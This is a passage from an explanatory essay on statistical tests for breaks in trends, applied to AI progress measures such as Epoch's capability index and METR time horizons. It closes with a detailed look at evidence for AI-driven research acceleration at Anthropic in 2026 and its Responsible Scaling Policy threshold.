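Two averages, one before the break and one after, always fit at least as well as a single average. The numerator of F measures how much better they fit, and the denominator measures the remaining scatter. If the drift never changed, F exceeds the 5% threshold only 5% of the time. That threshold is 4.54 for 17 changes and 3.84 for a very long series.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, the log of the record time fell by an average of 0.34 a month in the eight months to January 2025 and by 0.028 a month in the next nine. Here S₁ is 1.56 and S₂ is 1.15, so F is 5.5. By Chow's test, progress slowed, and a difference this large would appear by chance only about 3% of the time.

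The test needs a lot of data. Suppose an AI cost that was falling threefold a year starts falling ninefold a year. If the volatility K is 0.40, the expected gap exceeds the threshold once there are three years of data on each side of the break. If K is 0.86, the value from Farmer and Lafond's straight line, it takes seven years on each side.

### Choosing the date by eye

The 3% figure is correct only if the forecaster chose January 2025 before seeing the data. January 2025 stands out because the records stalled right after it, and a break at any other month gives a smaller F. Someone who picks the date from the chart has in effect run the test at every date and reported the largest result.

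Suppose a forecaster tests for a break at every date in the middle 70% of a long series and compares the largest F statistic with the ordinary 5% threshold of 3.84. If the drift is constant, the forecaster will still find a "break" about 40% of the time. In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how the largest F behaves when nothing has changed, which puts the threshold for a 5% error rate at about 8.7. The threshold isn't higher because tests at neighboring dates share nearly all their data. The search leaves out the ends of the series, where one odd value could produce a huge F.

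The speedrun's statistic of 5.5 is well below the 8.7 threshold, so the slowdown that was significant at a chosen date is not significant when the date is treated as unknown. The 8.7 threshold is for long series, and a 17-month series would need a somewhat higher one. Both tests also assume that volatility is the same before and after the break, but in the speedrun it fell from 0.40 to 0.046.

A forecaster can use Chow's lower threshold when the date of the suspected break comes from outside the series, such as the September 2024 release of the first reasoning models. Even then, the choice of date isn't fully independent of the data, because people tend to remember a release as a turning point if the trend changed afterwards.

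A test for one break can miss two. If progress speeds up for three years and then returns to its old pace, the average rates before and after any single date may be close. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published a method for finding several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors, subject to a minimum gap between breaks. The analyst then tests one break against none, two against one and so on, stopping when another break doesn't improve the fit enough. The threshold rises from about 8.6 for the first break to 10.1 for the second and 11.1 for the third. Three years of price data are unlikely to support more than one break.

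### A broken trend or a random walk

Economists had concluded that most long American economic series were random walks, because the usual tests could not rule that out. In 1989 Perron showed that those tests also fail to rule out a random walk when the series is a steady trend with temporary noise and a single break. Once he allowed for a break at the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock, he could reject the random walk for most of the series. Eric Zivot and Andrews replied in 1992 that Perron had chosen those dates after seeing the data, and that the evidence against a random walk was weaker once the test's thresholds allowed for this.

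A few good years in a row can also look like a steeper line on a chart when the underlying rate hasn't changed. In a random walk with a drift of −1.10 and a K of 0.40, the average over any three years has a standard error of 0.23. A cost that truly falls threefold a year will therefore seem to fall between 2.4-fold and 3.8-fold a year over about two-thirds of three-year stretches.

Fitting the lines to the costs rather than to their yearly changes makes this worse, because one permanent shock moves every later point and an ordinary F test treats each of those points as independent evidence of a new trend. Testing the yearly changes, as above, counts the shock once.

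A few years of data are not enough to reliably tell a steady drift with a large K from a changed drift with a small K. The choice still matters because a steady drift implies the old rate with wide error bars, while a changed drift implies a new rate with narrow ones. Farmer and Lafond found that older data improved their forecasts, which is some reason to start by assuming a steady drift with a large K.

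### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes a different route to the same question. Instead of testing for a break, it asks which shape of curve best predicts results that were not used to fit it. The study, from April 2026, covers four measures of the best available AI:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time
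- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | Progress it describes |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant rate |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and all others | A jump, a new rate or both |
| A line with at most one bend | One rate change, at whatever date fits best |
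| A line with a logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration that follows a power of time |
| Exponential | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | Growth that reaches infinity on a finite date |

The time horizon is already in logs, so a straight line there means exponential growth in task length.

Epoch AI scored the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, which works much like Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. It fitted each curve to the earliest four or five points, predicted all the later points, then added one more point and repeated the process. The first windows ended in January 2024 for the time horizon and June 2024 for the ECI. Epoch AI ranked the curves by their errors over the six months after each window, a period it had chosen in advance.

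It also prepared the data in four ways to check whether the result depended on which models were included. One version used only models that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score day by day, and one of these connected the records with sloping lines so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. It then dropped single points or blocks of data to see whether the winning curve changed.

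Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and this held in all four versions of the data. The pair of lines fit those three measures best. Reasoning models started higher than the others and then improved about two to three times as fast, so Epoch AI found both a jump and a rate change.

Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted the results best. Models taking the test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of progress would be hard to detect.

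*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts results on the same benchmark into task lengths and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Its figures look like a one-time jump with no lasting change in the growth rate. The horizon doubled about every 5.3 months from GPT-4 in June 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later. It then more than tripled in three months with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and afterwards doubled about every 6.5 months until February 2026. But the early values are very uncertain, with an interval of 4 to 51 minutes for GPT-4's 24-minute horizon.

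Epoch AI lists several limits to its study. On individual measures, other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so the study can't give a precise growth rate. Its check on the best-predicting model is an approximation, not a formal significance test. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

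The winning curve also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in January 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models that did not yet exist. The study is good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 is wrong, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change.

### The ECI before and after reasoning models

Epoch AI also publishes the two slopes for the ECI. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. The slopes are split by type of model, so the two groups overlap in time until February 2025.

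The highest published scores at the end of each quarter from March 2023 to June 2026 give 13 quarterly changes, which average 0.8 points up to June 2024 and 4.1 points after it. The middle column below gives the F-statistic for breaks at three dates, and the last column gives the F-statistic after adding one earlier quarter.

| First quarter at the new rate | F, starting with GPT-4 | F, with the quarter of GPT-4's release added |
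|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 22.7 | 0.4 |
| July–September 2024 | 12.5 | 0.4 |
| October–December 2024 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The largest F in the middle column is well above the threshold of about 12.2, which comes from dividing the 5% error rate among the ten possible dates with at least two changes on each side. But it occurs at a date in the spring of 2024, months before the first reasoning model. Other models were also speeding up then. The best of them gained about 3 points a year from March 2023 to June 2024 and about 11 a year over the following eight months.

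The last column shows how much the result depends on the starting point. The series begins on the day of GPT-4's release, and no model beat GPT-4 by more than half a point for over a year, so the slow early rate is partly a lull after a large jump. The last column adds one quarter before that release, using the 113 points of a GPT-3.5 version from June 2023 as a stand-in for the best model of late 2022. With that quarter included, GPT-4 adds 13 points in one quarter, the average rate before reasoning models nearly quadruples, and no break date gives an F above 2.

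Neither column is obviously right. If GPT-4 was a one-off jump, it should be left out of the estimate of the ordinary rate, and the rate did change in 2024. If leaps like GPT-4 are part of normal progress, the series has one very large shock and too few points to show a break. Epoch AI's April study includes a GPT-3.5 result from March 2022 but describes the acceleration relative to a straight line fitted from 2023 onward.

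### Scoring METR's doubling time

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 50 minutes. This trend works as a forecast because anyone can extend it and compare it with later models.

| Model or date | Horizon at a seven-month doubling | Measured horizon | Ratio |
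|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | about 5 hours | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | about 12 hours | 4.7 |
| Best public models, November 2026 | 6.6 hours | up to 27 hours, on new tasks | 4.1 |

Every model beat the forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's November update. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling time.

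The speed-up was gradual, which favors a rate change over a single jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from GPT-5's 2.3 hours, the 135-day rate would have given about 26 hours in November 2026, close to what METR measured, while the 210-day rate would have given 11. The more recent trend predicted this better, although in August 2025 it rested on only a few months of models.

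The 27 hours in the table was measured on a different set of tasks, so it doesn't belong on the same trend line as the earlier figures. A forecaster who joined Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to the 27 hours in November would get a doubling time of about eight months and conclude that progress had slowed sharply. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the older tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that the older set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours.

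In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised this to a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November is close to the original median, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show whether Cotra's January forecast or March judgment was more accurate.

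Growth rates within one set of tasks are safer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected if the error multiplies all horizons by the same factor, which shifts the trend line on a log chart without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR's longest tasks went to stronger human testers, but this has not been tested.

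Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes whether the trend describes real work. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI and METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. A change in the rate of progress on self-contained test tasks may therefore be real without indicating much about the rate elsewhere.

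### The sigmoid of February 2026

Some forecasters expected a slowdown instead. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's horizons for 15 leading models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then bends at an inflection point and levels off. Their fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper, so they argued that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

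The sigmoid's average squared error was less than a tenth of the exponential's. But this was a fit to known data, and the comparison favored the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimize errors in hours, whereas METR's exponential minimizes errors in log hours. They acknowledge this, and say they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to replace it with a rigorous one.

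A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point of the paper's sigmoid and had a horizon of 2.3 hours, so if the curve passes close to GPT-5, it must level off below about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was already above that ceiling, since METR had measured its horizon at about five hours in December. Opus 4.6 came out the same week as the paper with a horizon of 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* charts that miss and ranks it first among premature predictions of a plateau.

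Ge and colleagues also built a more careful model, in which an AI system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time, as each new technology takes over from the last, and then flatten once the technologies run out. This model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July and then plateaued. METR's November figures show no sign of a plateau, though one could still start later.

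METR had given a reason not to fit such S-curves. While growth is still exponential, the data cover only the left side of the S, so small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. When there is no theory of what sets the ceiling, Astral Codex Ten suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + x) chance of lasting at least x more. For a trend that began in 2019, that gives a 22% chance of ending within two years. But the rule doesn't predict whether a trend will end by speeding up or slowing down, and METR's trend has so far changed by getting steeper.

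### Stretching the axis

All of these results depend on the scale of the vertical axis. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 40, 50 and 60 on some index, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1,600, 2,500 and 3,600, with gaps of 900 and 1,100, so progress appears to accelerate. Taking logarithms makes the second gap smaller than the first, so progress appears to slow. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and no law of nature determines which one measures ability.

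The ECI avoids the worst of this by assuming that a model's chance of success follows the same S-shaped function of ability on every benchmark. A different function would space the models differently. The same caution applies to the acceleration measured at Anthropic, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve that could take any rising shape, and it came out nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one, so raising a time horizon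 from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A made-up example shows what a flat stretch can do. Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where all four doublings together add only one unit. An AI that gains exactly one unit of ability every six months then has these horizons:

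| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Horizon (minutes) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

Although ability rose at the same rate throughout, a forecaster at month 18 would report a dramatic acceleration, and one at month 30 would report that the acceleration had ended.

METR's own chart is less distorted than this. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled it to fit, the result matched METR's chart almost exactly (R² = 0.996). Because METR assumed a straight line, its chart may have been showing ability all along. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they did not test for acceleration. They warn mainly about the future, because tasks longer than a day may have flat or steep stretches of their own, which would bend the trend even if the pace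 of AI progress stayed the same.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a break at a date fixed in advance, the release of o1-preview, and found a related illusion that the nature of progress had changed. In METR's data, later models seem to gain mostly on harder tasks, but a single steadily rising ability reproduces most of that pattern, because earlier models had already scored close to full marks on the easy tasks. Newer models also usually run with newer supporting software, so a break in such data may come from the software. On programming problems that need no such software, a small real effect remained. Models released after the break solved about 25% of the hardest problems, compared with the 18% predicted from their results on easier ones.

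The cost of reaching a fixed score does not have this problem. Ten dollars is twice five dollars, and the score serves only as a threshold. In the example of the three scores, the first model to reach 50 is also the first to reach 2,500 on the squared scale, and it costs the same on both. Any rescaling of the index that keeps the models in order therefore leaves the cost curve unchanged. However, the curve measures only catch-up progress.

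Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. A test for a break in the cost curve for any one score would therefore tend to show a slowdown, even if the industry's pace never changed. It is fairer to compare scores the same length of time after models first reached them, for example the first-year fall in price for scores first reached in 2023 and for those first reached in 2025.

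## A disputed case: Anthropic's models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that scored well above the company's trend. By November METR had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because AI was doing part of the research. Critics interpret the same chart differently, and Anthropic has kept secret most of the evidence that might settle the argument.

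### Two models nine days apart

Anthropic tracks its progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with those on the public index. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the company's best models lay close to a straight line that rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored about 1 point above it, less than a month ahead.

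If Anthropic's methods had started to improve faster, both models should have benefited. Only Mythos Preview departed from the trend, which looks more like a jump than a change in the rate of progress. The obvious explanation is its size. Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus, and it cost about five times as much to use. Training a bigger model moves a developer along the curve of performance against cost without shifting the curve. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, puts that roughly on the industry's long-run trend in training compute.

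The opposite explanation also fits both models. Mythos Preview may have taken a normal amount of compute for its date, and Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 on much less than usual. Opus 4.7 would then have reached the old trend line with less compute, which is what faster progress in methods would look like. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the compute figures.

Opus 4.7 is also weak evidence on whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic probably used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, but Opus 4.7 came too soon after it to benefit much. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not affect the slope that Anthropic calculates from its best models, and a chart of record scores can't show this kind of return to trend.

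Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration depended heavily on where it put the break. With a break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86-fold. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. The second figure rests almost entirely on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and over a gap that short, a two-point error in either score changes the yearly rate by 12 points. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue. Based on interviews with the people involved, it credited the gains it could identify to human research, but it admitted it could not back this up in public.

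### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to test them.

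The report came out on November 5. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score and takes the choice of models as given. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which amounts to stretching the vertical axis, the ratio ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

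Adding other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, low early scores inflated the 1.9 ratio.

The unreleased models matter most for telling a one-time jump from a change in rate. METR dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the released models. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could support a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in pace. After such a step, the best models would have gained about 7 points in the next six months at the old rate, or about 14 at the new one. The unreleased models kept improving at the faster rate. Including them raised the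 estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic report on one of its Haiku models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, that means AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR called the judgment very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another favored a non-AI factor that is redacted in the report.

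Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might narrow the dispute without ending it. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, which METR itself considers far from ideal.

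### A jump with a smaller bend

METR's data rule out a jump with no change in pace afterwards, but not a jump followed by a change in pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. Better research tools take time to affect new models, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69.

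| Models included | Where the trend changes | New slope ÷ old slope |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best released models and Mythos Preview | Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| The same | Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones (METR) | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same, with other analysis choices | October 2025 | 1.1–2.9 |
| All developers' models (METR) | October 2025 | 1.4 |
| METR's data without the Sonnet models (dprkay) | Jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
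| The same, with a ten-week delay | Jump at Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

A statistical model with a jump has one more free parameter, so it should fit better even if no jump occurred. With so few AI models to fit, the better fit is weak evidence. Some of the data points also aren't independent. Two of METR's unreleased models share dates with released ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, so dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same underlying models.

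The Opus models alone have a slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line, and the two lines would soon cross if both continued. One likely reason for the steeper slope is that Anthropic can train Opus models on the outputs of Mythos models. That would be catch-up progress, which should slow as the gap closes. But dprkay thinks catch-up explains only part of the slope, because the newest Opus model is already close to the Mythos line.

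dprkay agrees with METR that the pace is now about double, but suspects it was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, the acceleration is more recent than METR's straight line implies, and may still be under way.

### A speed-up that arrived late

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began that year and is still running, proposed that Anthropic may have sped up because it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, rather than because AI was doing research. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and Anthropic's models show no sign of that speed-up. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, which is visible in the public index, so each company has sped up once. No one credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't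 good enough in 2024.

This explains the 1.4 better than METR's suggestions do. If other companies had already sped up during METR's baseline period, adding their models raises the old rate and lowers the ratio. But Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic was slow to scale up reasoning training as well as slow to adopt it.

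METR concedes part of this by allowing a large role for other factors in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, replies that what started the acceleration need not be what sustains it. In Cotra's reading of the report, AI is probably most of the reason that progress is still fast. METR's grounds for that conclusion are redacted, and Cotra, who works at METR, did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

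Data from OpenAI provide a partial check. If reasoning training was the full explanation, OpenAI should have had no second break when AI agents became useful. In November OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The figures are for models before any reasoning training, so reasoning training can't explain that sevenfold change.

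Ordinary human work might explain the steep part of the curve. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training. Then, around March 2026, a model codenamed Spud combined two years of accumulated research, and OpenAI had plenty of spare compute to scale up further. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI is working through a backlog, and it should flatten once OpenAI catches up. Neither gw nor METR can test that without knowing how much compute went into each point.

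### Benchmarks, real work and Google

Naam's complaint that benchmarks overstate how well models do real work applies to all of these scores. A public index implied that September's best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks four times out of five. That is 133 times the figure OpenAI published for its own staff's work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's.

A large gap is a problem for METR's ratio if it is growing, as Naam says it is. If benchmarks overstated every model's ability by the same factor, the level would be wrong but the acceleration could still be right. No one can check whether the gap is growing at Anthropic, which has not published comparable data on its staff's work. METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks and called the link to broader ability uncertain, so Naam's objection applies more to people who treat the twofold figure as a measure of AI in general.

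Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) describes an internal capability index that rose at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to extra compute and organizational investment.

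Claude also writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, so the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to whether progress has accelerated. The two companies may differ in how much their researchers use AI to choose and run experiments, or only in how they built their indexes.

By late November DeepMind's position looked less clear. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called AI's contribution to building its successors a significant factor in the lab's latest gains. This could reflect a real change within two months, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking more loosely than the October report. Both statements could also be true, because improvements get harder to find over time and AI assistance may only be making up for that. The index would then stay on its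 old trend while AI did more of the work.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed, according to Cotra's rough calculation. Measured in logs, growth in effective compute is growth in training compute plus growth in the efficiency of methods. If training compute keeps growing as before and accounts for half the total growth, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If it accounts for a third, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

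Better methods in turn come from both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of researchers' output, so a 2- to 3-fold gain needs 4 to 9 times the output. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Douglas and Verstyuk's estimate that labor matters four times as much as compute would lower the requirement to between 2.4 and 4, before Cotra's adjustment.

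Some evidence suggests that researchers are this much faster, but it's poor. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. A similar poll about Mythos Preview, with 130 responses, had given about 4 times. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) looked instead at the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This inference depends on the new code being as good as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

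How much a gain in researcher speed accelerates progress is just as uncertain. In the spring Anthropic said that a 4-fold gain for its staff less than doubled the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt estimated that the same 4-fold gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast. If both relations are power laws, the 12-fold gain from October implies progress 1.6 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's. AI assistance could therefore plausibly have caused a doubling, but the polls can't show that it did.

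### Anthropic's threshold

Before METR arrived, Anthropic had committed itself to a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as models become more capable. As Cotra summarizes the version effective from July 2026, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

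Fixing a number in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards how much acceleration is too much. The baseline is sensible too, because comparing with a slow period would exaggerate the change. METR didn't quite use that baseline for its ratio of 1.9. It compared the new slope with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that time. If the fastest sustained stretch had been 15% above the average for the period, the ratio would fall to about 1.65.

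The policy, as summarized, also leaves open which measure to use and how certain the result must be. This matters because the estimate is so close to the threshold of 2. METR's interval, taken at face value, implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. With the same relative error, any estimate between about 1.4 and 2.5 would have a 95% interval that includes 2, so either verdict could be argued.

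Assessments have varied. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had put research well ahead of where it would otherwise be, but not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident in this conclusion because its task-based tests had begun to saturate. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

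In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, which a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

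Part of the disagreement comes from mixing two comparisons. The August report compared the pace of research with what it would be without AI, whereas the July policy compares the rate of progress with an earlier rate. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could double the pace relative to a world without it while the measured rate rose much less, so a company could pass one test and fail the other in the same month.

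For an early warning, the cautious reading is the reasonable one. Anthropic's policy requires only a plausible cause and allows the company to act on an expected rate. The published evidence supports "plausibly crossed" but not a definite yes, because the estimate is below 2 and analysis choices alone can move it between 1.1 and 2.9.

### Data that would separate the readings

The readings imply different scores for Anthropic's best model a year from now. METR's new slope is about 29 points a year, and the old one is about 15.

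| Reading | Expected AECI gain over the next year | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A jump at Mythos Preview, then the old rate | 15 points | Later models run parallel to the old line, which the unreleased ones already fail to do |
| A jump plus a smaller bend | 25 points | The gap below METR's line widens slowly |
| One lasting speed-up from reasoning training | 29 points | The pace stays the same however good the AI tools become |
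| AI assistance that compounds | 37 points, if the ratio climbs steadily from 1.9 to 3 | Each better internal model brings a further speed-up after a delay |

For the public index, Epoch AI gives recent reasoning models 90% intervals of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points on either side. If AECI scores are about as precise, one new model's score could distinguish 15 points from 29, or 29 from 37, but not 25 from 29. The compounding case has the largest consequences. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of it reaches superintelligence within a year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

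If Anthropic publishes the compute behind each model, a forecaster needn't wait a year. Plotting AECI against compute would show whether Mythos Preview was above trend for its size or just large, and whether Opus 4.7 reached the old trend line with little compute. METR has seen the compute figures and rejected compute as the cause of the acceleration, which is the best evidence outsiders have. But that finding is about the change in slope and may not apply to the step at Mythos Preview.

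Compute figures wouldn't separate the effect of AI assistance from the effects of hiring or late gains in reasoning training. That requires comparing groups with different access to the assistance. Anthropic could give its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams first and compare their results with other teams' after a few months, although the quality of research ideas is hard to score and teams share what they learn. Comparing companies is easier but much less reliable, since Google and Anthropic differ in many ways besides their AI tools.

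Testing Naam's objection would take at least a year of figures from Anthropic on the length of real tasks its staff hand to AI, like those OpenAI and Google publish. If those lengths grew at twice their earlier rate, they would support the benchmark trend. New benchmarks would also help, because METR warns that Anthropic's are becoming saturated. A saturated test can hide an acceleration, just as tuning a model to a test can create the appearance of one.
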